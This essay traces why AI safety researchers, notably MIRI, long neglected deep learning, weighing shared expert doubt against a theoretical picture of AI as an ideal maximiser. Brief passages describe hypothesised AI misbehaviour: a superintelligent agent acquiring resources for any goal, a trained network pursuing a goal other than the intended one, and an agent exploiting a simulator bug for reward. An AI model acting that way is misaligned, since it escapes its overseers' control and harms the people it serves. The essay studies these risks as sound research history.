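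Suppose, for illustration, that general AI has a 20 per cent chance of coming early, and that the chance of it being prosaic is 40 per cent if it comes early and 5 per cent if it comes late. The overall chance of prosaic AI is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12 per cent. If work on the early cases counts ten times as much as work on the late ones, prosaic AI accounts for (0.08 × 10 + 0.04) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8) = 30 per cent of the total importance. Someone could therefore be quite sceptical about deep learning and still think it deserved nearly a third of the field's effort.

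People at MIRI could accept all these probabilities and still decline to do the work, because they thought prosaic AI was probably impossible to align. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. If this one had none, he wanted strong evidence of that, because safety would then depend on persuading developers to hold back or use another approach. He was more optimistic about success than MIRI, and he also set a lower standard for it. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thought MIRI was aiming for a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built it.

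### Kaufman's interviews

In July 2017 Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer involved in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), spent several weeks asking machine-learning and safety researchers why they disagreed about AI risk. Amodei, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 research plan that used a cleaning robot as an example, were among those who helped him.

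Kaufman described three camps in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017). He thought most machine-learning researchers considered general AI too distant for anyone to make progress on its safety. Others thought general AI might come soon from systems like the existing ones, or that lessons from those systems would carry over even if it came later. This view seemed especially common among people trying to build general AI. MIRI and its supporters wanted a theory of intelligence and decision-making first.

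The next day, in *Technical Distance to AGI* (2017), he suggested that one number, the chance that current systems would lead to general AI within ten years, might explain much of the dispute. He guessed that most of the people he had talked to would agree that if the chance was 10 per cent, the problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would be very important for safety. They would also agree, he guessed, that if it was below 1 per cent, those problems would still be interesting and useful for existing products, but nobody should work on them for altruistic reasons.

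These thresholds combine doubts about feasibility with doubts about timing. A researcher who gave deep learning a 40 per cent chance of eventually producing general AI, but only a 2 per cent chance by 2027, would fall between them. The average respondent to the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, who gave HLMI about a 10 per cent chance within nine years by any method, probably would too. Kaufman offered no guidance for people between the thresholds, who may have included many experts.

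A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), he wrote that his hypothesis was wrong, and that people who thought useful work was possible did not differ from those who disagreed mainly in how far away they thought general AI was. He did not offer another main cause, but his posts describe several disagreements that would have remained even if both groups had agreed on how far away it was.

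One disagreement was about whether research on present systems would carry over to later ones. Kaufman's second camp included people who expected a long wait but thought that what they learned now would still apply. Researchers also disagreed about whether theory can advance for years without tests on real systems, and whether a system needs a proof of safety or just a good record. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Kaufman that the AI risk community was making deductions that were consistent with each other but that nobody had checked against the world. Littman argued that if nobody can tell whether such work is progress, it probably isn't. That is an objection to MIRI's theory, and someone could hold it whether they were very optimistic about deep learning or expected nothing from it.

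Kaufman had also wondered whether companies would do the necessary work anyway, since they want their products to behave well. Amodei persuaded him that companies would tend to underinvest in safety and transparency, because these are difficult research areas with more benefit in the long run than in the short run. Amodei also argued that there were far more promising research directions than researchers, so what the field explored depended heavily on what individuals found interesting. If Amodei was right, doubters could not assume that somebody else would cover deep learning.

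*Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017) is the clearest statement of the academic view. Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, thought that general AI was possible and might be a serious problem, but that nobody could work on it productively yet. Before the conversation, he had looked at *Concrete Problems* and at the paper on training a simulated robot from people's choices between video clips. He thought both were good machine learning research but very unlikely to make general AI safer, because general AI systems would look very different from existing ones. If those systems used deep learning at all, he expected it to handle specific tasks and not to be a critical component.

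Part of his reason was that learning from people usually meant learning a utility function, which he considered a poor description of how people behave. He also thought there were deep questions about intelligence that nobody yet understood. Kaufman pressed him on why the eventual systems would look so different, but they could not get any further. In other conversations too, Kaufman found that people had very different intuitions about how far away general AI was and whether present work would transfer.

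Wiedenbeck's position is consistent, and it shows how someone could take the risk seriously and still see no reason to work on deep learning. But it relies on high confidence that the work would not transfer. The paper about the simulated robot is now a counterexample, since companies use its central technique to train language models. Those models may not lead to general AI, but the research remained useful even though the systems changed greatly.

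### Could the work wait?

When Kaufman wrote up his conclusions in September 2017 (*Superintelligence Risk Project*), he still thought general AI was a long way off and would take much more technical work. He was unsure whether AI risk should be a high priority. He still gave several reasons to work on current systems: early results can open up later research, a field needs trained people before it urgently needs their results, and extremely capable systems may follow plainly weak ones with little warning.

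But he thought later researchers would have better hardware and more discoveries to build on, and would waste less effort on problems that turned out not to matter. After talking to researchers, he leaned towards thinking that waiting had the larger advantages, and he judged the work "moderately more efficient to do later". He recommended slow, steady growth, mostly to build a field.

Some early work on neural networks would have become obsolete. A researcher who built a tool in 2015 to explain how recurrent networks translate sentences would have had to rework much of it when transformers replaced those networks. The method of training from human preferences lasted longer because it needs only a system that learns from a reward. A doubter in 2010 could not easily have known whether her project would last, and she would have had fewer working systems to try ideas on.

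But waiting also has risks. Suppose each hour of work will be three times as productive in ten years. Four researchers could then do slightly more in a year than ten can now, but only if those four exist and already know the subject. If AI arrives in seven years, the hours saved for later will go unused. Researchers therefore needed some confidence about timing to justify waiting, and AlphaGo had just shown how badly experts could misjudge it.

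The argument gives a doubter a reason to start with theory. MIRI's mathematical problems needed little hardware, so cheaper chips would not have made them much easier. A researcher who expected a long wait for general AI could study them first and leave deep learning until it had matured. This order is sensible for someone who thinks general AI is 40 years away, but bad if it is 15 years away.

Kaufman also worried that other scientists would come to think of AI safety as something serious people did not do. Many of the researchers he spoke to associated it with MIRI, and disliked MIRI's approach. He compared the risk to the hostility between cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and mainstream research on freezing living tissue. He thought that people who did good work on deep learning and cared about safety would help prevent such a split, even if their results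 never applied to general AI. In his view this was most of the work's present value, and it hardly depended on how likely deep learning was to lead to general AI.

### Could theory cover every route?

If MIRI's theory would help with any kind of AI, as MIRI hoped, s in the invented example is close to 1 and neglecting deep learning does little harm. Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, examined the theory's prospects before deciding how much of it his organisation should support. His *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017) considered the part of agent foundations that sought a complete theory of reasoning and decision-making. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still called this work one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

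Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for this research. He was most convinced by a simple version, in which advanced AI will have enormous effects and people may at some point be unable to intervene. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should develop that account first.

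He accepted a good deal of this, including that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would supply what was missing, and he put rough numbers on his doubts:

- about 25 per cent that the theory would apply to advanced AI systems;
- about 20 per cent that a mature version would significantly help to make them safe, if researchers did little other safety work;
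- about 75 per cent that other research was more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of;
- about 10 per cent that a mature version of the theory would significantly help, once he took that other research into account.

He reached these figures by judgement, not calculation. Multiplying the 20 per cent by the remaining 25 per cent would give 5 per cent, half his final figure.

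His main evidence was that he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone to repair or design a real AI system. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. He also thought that any practical approximation of such a theory might need too much computing power, or might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

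Dewey added that much of his 25 per cent came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the systems of 2017. If he was right, MIRI's theory was mostly useful if general AI did not come from deep learning, and was poor preparation if it did. In that case, s is much closer to 0 than to 1, and the best number of people on deep learning in the example rises back towards two. It also suggests that theorists relied more on doubt about deep learning than their claims of generality implied. Alongside its older theory, MIRI also had a machine-learning agenda, which the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes, to prepare for general AI that did come from deep learning.

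Dewey also considered that few AI researchers supported the theory. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers. Their reviews, along with input from Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, suggested that the theory had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey acknowledged that experts can miss good research, because he thought professional philosophers had mostly overlooked MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered a significant advance.

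He still wanted to support some of it. He thought a 10 per cent chance of significant help was worth paying for, particularly since other funders and researchers were likely to neglect the subject. He also thought MIRI was already about the right size. By similar reasoning, a theorist in 2010 who gave neural networks a 10 per cent chance of leading to general AI, and could see that nobody was working on their safety, had a reason to want a few people working on them.

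### The replies to Dewey

Soares mostly accepted Dewey's summary of MIRI's case but corrected its emphasis. He thought a serious flaw would most likely not cause a catastrophe, because the system would either not work or be so obviously misaligned that its developers would not release it. He worried about early decisions that seem small but are hard to reverse, and compared them to the choice in the early 1970s of how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security faults decades later. He also expected theory to help in the way Bayesian probability helps in machine learning, where engineers use it to justify and choose methods even though it does not describe a whole system.

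Another participant made a similar point using an example from ordinary software. Programs that run several processes at once can fail when two of them change the same data, or when each waits forever for the other. Engineers use a special logic to state exactly how the processes should behave over time, though it doesn't cover the program's speed or screen design. A theory of reasoning could likewise help with one part of a deep learning system. This fairly answers the complaint that nobody could describe a whole network with axioms, but the lack of precedents that Dewey pointed out still counts against it.

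Wei Dai, an independent researcher who had followed both programmes, said that Christiano's version of training systems on human reasoning might look better than MIRI's work only because critics had not yet found its faults, as it had received perhaps a tenth as much public discussion. Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were concrete enough to write as code, and that many of their problems would eventually arise for MIRI too. For example, an ideal reasoner that picks the simplest explanation of its data can generalise badly in unfamiliar situations, as a neural network can.

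Wei Dai also pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on its MIRI grant had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Open Philanthropy had apparently not consulted similar critics before it gave money to OpenAI. Someone, apparently Steinhardt, replied that he was "pretty critical of deep learning" but still thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea. He thus judged how much support the method deserved separately from how much confidence he had in it.

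### The risk of helping deep learning along

The calculation also assumes that safety work on deep learning does no harm. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, disputes this in *What just happened?*, a post from August 2026. He argues that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI systems more capable over the previous decade, and that their work helped the three leading companies push towards general AI in the name of safety.

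Training from human preferences supports his argument, because it began as safety research but also made language models more useful, and so more profitable. If such work makes powerful AI arrive sooner, it is less valuable than it would otherwise be. The best number of people working on deep learning could then be lower than the formula suggests, even for someone certain that deep learning will succeed.

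In the discussion under his preceding post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, Ngo accepts that events have vindicated the forecast that general AI could come from known methods. But he says prosaic AI was both a forecast and a research strategy, and that the two are less closely related than they seem. Other participants replied that the harm is hard to measure, because nobody knows how quickly companies would have advanced without safety researchers. One argued that a leading company worried about losing control of AI is better than whichever would have replaced it.

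This objection gives safety researchers a reason to avoid working on deep learning that doesn't depend on doubting it. The more likely a researcher thinks deep learning is to succeed, the more reason she has to worry about speeding it up.

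## How can shared doubt be told apart from the influence of a theoretical framing?

MIRI paid little attention to neural networks in 2008, but both explanations predict this, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Useful evidence has to be more likely under one explanation than the other. This table lists what each one predicts in four areas.

| Evidence | If shared doubt was the cause | If the picture of AI as an ideal maximiser was the cause |
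|---|---|---|
| Timing | Safety researchers turn to deep learning when machine-learning experts do | Their interest has little to do with expert opinion |
| Comparison of people | Doubters neglect it, whatever their theory of AI | People with this picture neglect it, whatever they expect of deep learning |
| Reasons given at the time | It won't work | Nobody can see how it works, or the theory holds for any method |
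| Conduct after AlphaGo | They start to work on it | They carry on with theory |

### When did they change their minds?

MIRI was late to accept one claim about deep learning and early to take another seriously.

MIRI came late to the view that deep learning would contribute to general AI. Within about three years of AlexNet's victory in 2012, deep networks were the standard tool for recognising images and speech. In its agenda of December 2014, MIRI still took no position on method, and it published its first agenda on machine learning in 2016. If its staff had been following expert opinion, we would expect them to have moved sooner. But a delay of a few years is not very surprising in a small group of mathematicians with other projects under way. Legg and Amodei had no such delay because they worked with neural networks themselves.

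MIRI was early to consider that existing methods might be nearly enough for general AI. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that many of his colleagues were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress". Several MIRI staff wrote parts of this announcement, which Soares endorsed as a whole. They disagreed about how soon general AI would arrive, and he would not commit MIRI to a plan that was safe only if it came soon, but he discussed how valuable MIRI's work would be if deep learning was already very close to general AI. More than six years later, three quarters of those who answered the AAAI's question still thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI.

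MIRI's staff in 2018 probably doubted deep learning less than most experts did, although planning for a possibility is different from believing in it. Doubt shared with experts is therefore a poor explanation of why MIRI's staff avoided deep learning after that.

### Who neglected it?

If shared doubt was a much stronger cause than the theoretical framing, or the reverse, comparing people who had only one of them should show the difference.

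| | Pictured AI as an ideal maximiser | Did not rely on that picture |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted deep learning | Yudkowsky in 2008: neglected it. Russell: did safety research that didn't depend on it | Marcus: studied and criticised it. Steinhardt: worked on the safety of learning systems. Wiedenbeck: saw no useful safety work to do on it |
| Took it seriously as a route to general AI | Legg: helped to build it and worked on its safety. Soares in 2018: looked for a replacement | Amodei: helped to build it and worked on its safety |

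Yudkowsky and Russell both expressed doubts about neural networks, and both reasoned about AI in terms of ideal agents and their preferences. Marcus doubted deep learning because of what he knew about children's minds, and his theory did not involve an ideal maximiser. Because he was not a safety researcher, his case can only show whether doubt by itself leads people to stop paying attention to deep learning. It did not have that effect on him, since he had trained networks himself and followed the field closely.

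Steinhardt is a better test because he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* despite apparently being critical of deep learning. Wiedenbeck, the lecturer at Swarthmore, had similar doubts and saw no point in such work. But he was also sceptical of utility functions, so the idea of an ideal maximiser can't have led him to that conclusion.

Legg is the most informative case because he held a very pure version of the maximiser picture. In 2007 he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence:

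Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The score Υ of an agent π is the sum of the total reward V it can expect in every computable environment μ, with simpler environments counting for more. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousand times less (2¹⁰ = 1,024). AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, has the highest possible score. Three years after publishing this definition, Legg co-founded DeepMind, which trained neural networks to collect reward in Atari games.

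He was still combining the two in November 2018, when he and several colleagues published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wanted agents that could find surprising solutions, like a move AlphaGo had played that no human would have recommended, but would not exploit a simulator bug to get a high score. They planned to learn a reward from a user's feedback and then train an agent to pursue it. In this case, the maximiser picture led directly to work on deep learning.

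In this table, three of the five doubters neglected deep learning, as did one of the three people who took it seriously as a path to general AI. Three of the four people who used the maximiser picture neglected deep learning, compared with one of the four who did not use it. Neglect is therefore more closely associated with the picture than with doubt, but these are eight hand-picked people, and reclassifying one of them would change the result. Yudkowsky and Soares were also colleagues, so they hardly count as independent cases. Employment complicates the comparison too, because someone who takes a job at a deep learning company will not neglect deep learning, and working there may raise her opinion of it.

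Individual cases separate doubt from framing better than the totals do. Steinhardt's case shows that doubt was not enough to cause neglect, and Soares's shows that it was not necessary. The cases of Legg and Wiedenbeck show the same about the maximiser picture. Soares differed from Legg mainly in what he thought people must know before building a powerful system. He wanted them to apply such systems only where they had a good theoretical understanding of what they were doing. If a framing kept MIRI away from deep learning, it was probably this demand for prior understanding more than the idea of maximising utility.

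### What reasons did they give?

In 2008 Yudkowsky objected to both the poor results of neural networks and their opacity, so we can't tell from his early writing whether his doubt was the one others shared or came from his theoretical framing.

MIRI's later reasons are more one-sided. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), Open Philanthropy's copy of the agent foundations agenda, argues that an artificial agent could be dangerous without a human lust for power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would have an incentive to acquire them. It could use more computers whether its goal was to prove theorems or to cure a disease. The argument applies equally to a neural network and a logical program, so a reader who accepts it has less reason to ask which will come first.

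The 2018 announcement accepts that deep learning might lead to general AI. Soares noted that evolution had produced human intelligence through step-by-step improvement, without any understanding. He inferred that engineers could reach general AI in the same way, without understanding concepts such as "optimisation" or "aim". He worried that a network trained very hard for one purpose might end up pursuing another. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people ended up wanting things that merely used to go with this, such as sweet food, and they invented contraception. In a footnote, he allowed that descendants of deep learning might be the easiest path both to AI that people could align and to AI that they could not.

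He gave a separate reason, based on safety rather than feasibility, for not trying to make existing networks more robust. He thought that even with major progress on robustness, a general AI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice".

People don't always know or publish their real reasons. A researcher who privately thinks a method is a dead end may criticise its safety instead, because that annoys fewer colleagues. But Soares had little reason to hide such a doubt in 2018, when many respected scientists were openly saying that deep learning was not enough for general AI.

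### What did MIRI do after AlphaGo?

AlphaGo gave doubters a good reason to turn to deep learning, and MIRI seemed to do so for a while. It published its machine-learning agenda within months of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. The shared-doubt explanation predicts this, but Soares attributed the agenda to new staff rather than a change of strategy. MIRI later called 2017 "a big transitional year", in which it took on projects that needed much more hands-on programming.

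These projects were not about deep learning. MIRI was searching for a transparent alternative to gradient descent, and it wanted to build parts of a thinking system that people could follow, without going back to classical symbolic AI. It also planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet tried out in software. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language closely linked to mathematical logic. Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be recognizing cats in pictures any time soon. He wrote that MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks", though he found contact with such a lively field stimulating.

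MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Soares recalled being puzzled at the age of ten that 8 plus infinity is still infinity. Ten years later it no longer puzzled him, because he had learned the right concepts, which mathematicians had already worked out. He thought that people discussing how to align an AI were in the same position as he had been at ten. MIRI wanted to find better concepts first, which developers could later apply to whatever they were building.

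The programme had much in common with MIRI's earlier theory. Soares told potential recruits that if logical induction did not excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. Benya Fallenstein had begun the programme's predecessor about three years earlier, around the end of 2015, probably before AlphaGo's victories were public. The programme was therefore probably not a reaction to AlphaGo.

MIRI's conduct is better explained by its theoretical framing than by shared doubt. If doubt had been the main obstacle, MIRI should have moved towards deep learning as its respect for it grew. Instead, rapid progress made its staff want to work faster on something else.

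The staff may also have left deep learning to others because of their training. Soares described a shared taste for getting the foundations right, and wrote that many of his colleagues came from physics or liked formal logic and probability theory. People with those skills could expect to contribute more by working on theory than by competing with DeepMind's engineers. That would have been a sensible reason to choose theory even if they had neither doubted deep learning nor objected to it.

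After 2018 it is difficult to judge MIRI by its conduct, because it decided to keep most of its results private by default. Soares worried that the results might speed up AI, and he could not tell in advance whether they would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces a number with a lower and an upper bound, so that the square root of something between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and nobody could use it to speed up AI. Probability theory, however, helped researchers discover modern machine learning.

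### Why trust experts on one question and not on another?

Safety researchers were used to disagreeing with experts. In the 2000s many AI scientists thought general AI was impossible or too distant to worry about, and safety researchers had built careers on the opposite view. If expert opinion did not stop them worrying about AI, it seems odd that it would have stopped them studying neural networks. Anyone who explains their neglect of neural networks by expert doubt has to say why they deferred to experts on that subject but not on general AI.

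One possible reason is that AI scientists know how their methods work but have no special knowledge of how the results will affect society.

Grace (2017), who worked in the safety field and had led the previous year's survey of machine-learning researchers, openly reasoned this way. On 25 September 2017 she wrote about what those researchers thought the public misunderstood. She was not too worried about disagreeing with them on unemployment or machines that fight people, because these were social questions that the relevant social scientists had not settled either. But if she disagreed with them about the state of AI and how easily people could extend it, she wrote, "it would be truly shocking if I were in the right". She tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought.

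She also suspected that the researchers had partly misread people like her. Her impression was that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, so they suppose that anyone who is worried must expect the danger soon.

Grace's example shows that selective deference existed and that it could increase a safety researcher's doubt as late as 2017. It explains MIRI's behaviour less well. Only weeks later, Yudkowsky argued that experts' sense of their distance from general AI was unreliable, so he rejected the part of their opinion that Grace had accepted. Knowing how a method works also doesn't necessarily mean knowing where it will lead in 30 years. And from about 2013 the specialists in question were increasingly enthusiastic about neural networks, at least as part of the answer. Someone who trusted specialists on methods should then have begun to study the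 method they were all adopting.

But safety researchers could have shared the experts' doubt without deferring to them. In 2008 anyone could see that neural networks had disappointed people for some twenty years, and a safety researcher who ignored expert opinion might have drawn the same conclusion from that record as the experts did. The objection about selective trust does not apply to this version of the shared-doubt explanation. This version also fits Yudkowsky better, because he always gave his own arguments about neural networks and did not appeal to what most experts thought. If it is right, people should have changed their minds as the evidence changed, and to a fair extent he did.

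### How the two causes can combine

A researcher's view of AI affects which doubts she finds persuasive. If she thinks of intelligence as an approximation to ideal reasoning, she will probably take Pearl's argument about causes seriously, because it identifies something that a good reasoner needs and a pattern-matcher lacks. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power may not persuade her, because it does not explain how the computations produce thought. Someone who thinks of intelligence as whatever evolution happened to produce could easily take Moravec's estimate seriously and find Pearl's argument unpersuasive, even if both researchers have read the same papers.

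Doubt about existing methods can also lead a researcher to adopt a theoretical framing. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that symbolic AI would fail at any scale, and he expected little from the usual neural networks. Someone who distrusts every existing method but still expects general AI has no particular machine to study, so a theory that applies to any machine is one of the few useful things left to work on. The researcher can keep working on the theory even after the doubt has gone, because by the time networks improve, they have colleagues, unfinished proofs and a reputation in the subject.

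When two causes are both present, it may be impossible to say which was responsible. In an invented example, a researcher will work on deep learning only if she sees at least a 20 per cent chance that the work will matter. It will matter only if deep learning leads to general AI and such a system can be made safe. She doubts the first condition and gives it a 20 per cent chance. Her theory makes her distrust opaque systems, so she gives the second a 10 per cent chance if the first is met.

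| | Thinks safety has a 10% chance | Thinks safety has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives deep learning a 20% chance | 2% | 10% |
| Gives deep learning an 80% chance | 8% | 40% |

She starts in the top left corner, far below her threshold. Convincing her that deep learning will work raises the figure only to 8 per cent, and convincing her instead that networks can be safe raises it only to 10 per cent, so she needs to change her mind about both to reach the threshold. Either her doubt or her theory would have been enough to cause her neglect. MIRI in 2018 looks rather like a researcher who had moved from the top left to the bottom left of this table.

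### How people explain it now

Critics and defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain MIRI's late turn to deep learning differently. Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, gives some support to both explanations, but spends much more space on Yudkowsky's unchanged conclusions than on the doubt he shared with mainstream researchers. The book stresses that companies now grow AI by training it instead of designing it, and treats this as a reason to expect strange goals. But according to Collier, Yudkowsky already expected strange goals in 2006, when he assumed that people would design AI by hand. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because the book uses facts about present systems only when they support the thesis.

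If Collier is right about 2006, Yudkowsky's beliefs about how people would build AI had little influence on his main conclusion. That is close to the framing explanation. MIRI's defenders say something similar, though they consider this independence a strength.

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms of MIRI agreed emphatically that the essential danger does not depend on any particular design. He said the book discusses present systems because readers know them and because they show how little anyone understands their inner workings. But he disputed Collier's claim that the old argument was about an AI's values changing suddenly as it rewrote itself. "To my memory this was never the argument," Harms replied. As he recalled it, the problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or how to build a process that would arrive at them.

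Collier conceded in the discussion that some of her wording about a rapid "intelligence explosion" had been inaccurate, but she still held that MIRI's case depends on a large jump from all earlier systems to the first general AI. This matters for the neglect of deep learning, because someone who expects such a jump will not learn much from present networks, even if she is sure that deep learning will produce the first general AI. Harms guessed that Yudkowsky would call work on present systems insufficient, not irrelevant.

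Other critics blame MIRI's style of thought more directly. One practitioner, who had worked on and off around machine learning since the 1990s, compared MIRI's papers of the 2010s to the logic-based Cyc project. He thought both had assumed that the workings of intelligence could be made mostly readable. Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for years. The practitioner, who had formed his impression mainly from the papers' abstracts, accepted the correction.

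An early supporter of deep learning was more generous, arguing that MIRI had missed an opportunity by not studying neural networks and the human brain, but that it was still reasonable for one team to prepare for the possibility that deep learning would fail. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself in the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, also gave a mixed judgement. He called the agent foundations work a clear success for its time. He thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing.

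All these accounts come from people who know that deep learning succeeded, which affects how they read old texts. A sentence such as "I'm no fan of neurons" was a passing remark in 2008 and now looks like a failed forecast. The words have also changed meaning. Most of the networks that Yudkowsky mocked were small and had little in common with a transformer, so his defenders can say he was right about those. His critics answer that research directions matter more than finished systems, and that he gave no sign of expecting this direction to go far.

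People also simplify what they remember, which may be how the withdrawn forum story about Yudkowsky and symbolic AI arose. Someone could easily misremember "he doubts deep learning" as "he prefers symbolic AI", although many methods are neither deep learning nor symbolic AI, including evolutionary programs and most statistical techniques.

The examples a critic selects may also be unrepresentative. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* was meant to show that an overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. Its examples were the first that came to mind, and the critic then realised he was not sure they had been the main beliefs behind the work. Few critics admit this, but anyone who picks quotations from thousands of pages faces the same difficulty.

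Both sides also have a stake in whether MIRI's argument depended on the method used to build AI. If it did, a mistake about neural networks gives critics a reason to distrust MIRI's present forecasts; otherwise, the mistake does little damage to its credibility. One defender has suggested that Yudkowsky would probably have kept quiet even if he had seen the potential of neural networks, to avoid encouraging people to build something unsafe. A critic replied that someone with that motive would have avoided the subject, whereas Yudkowsky wrote several posts disparaging neural networks.

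The critic added that a researcher can prove she privately foresaw something. She can write down her prediction, run it through a function that turns it into a meaningless string of characters, and publish only the string. When she reveals the text years later, anyone can check that it produces the same string. Without such a record, a claim that someone privately expected deep learning to work deserves much less weight than what they published.
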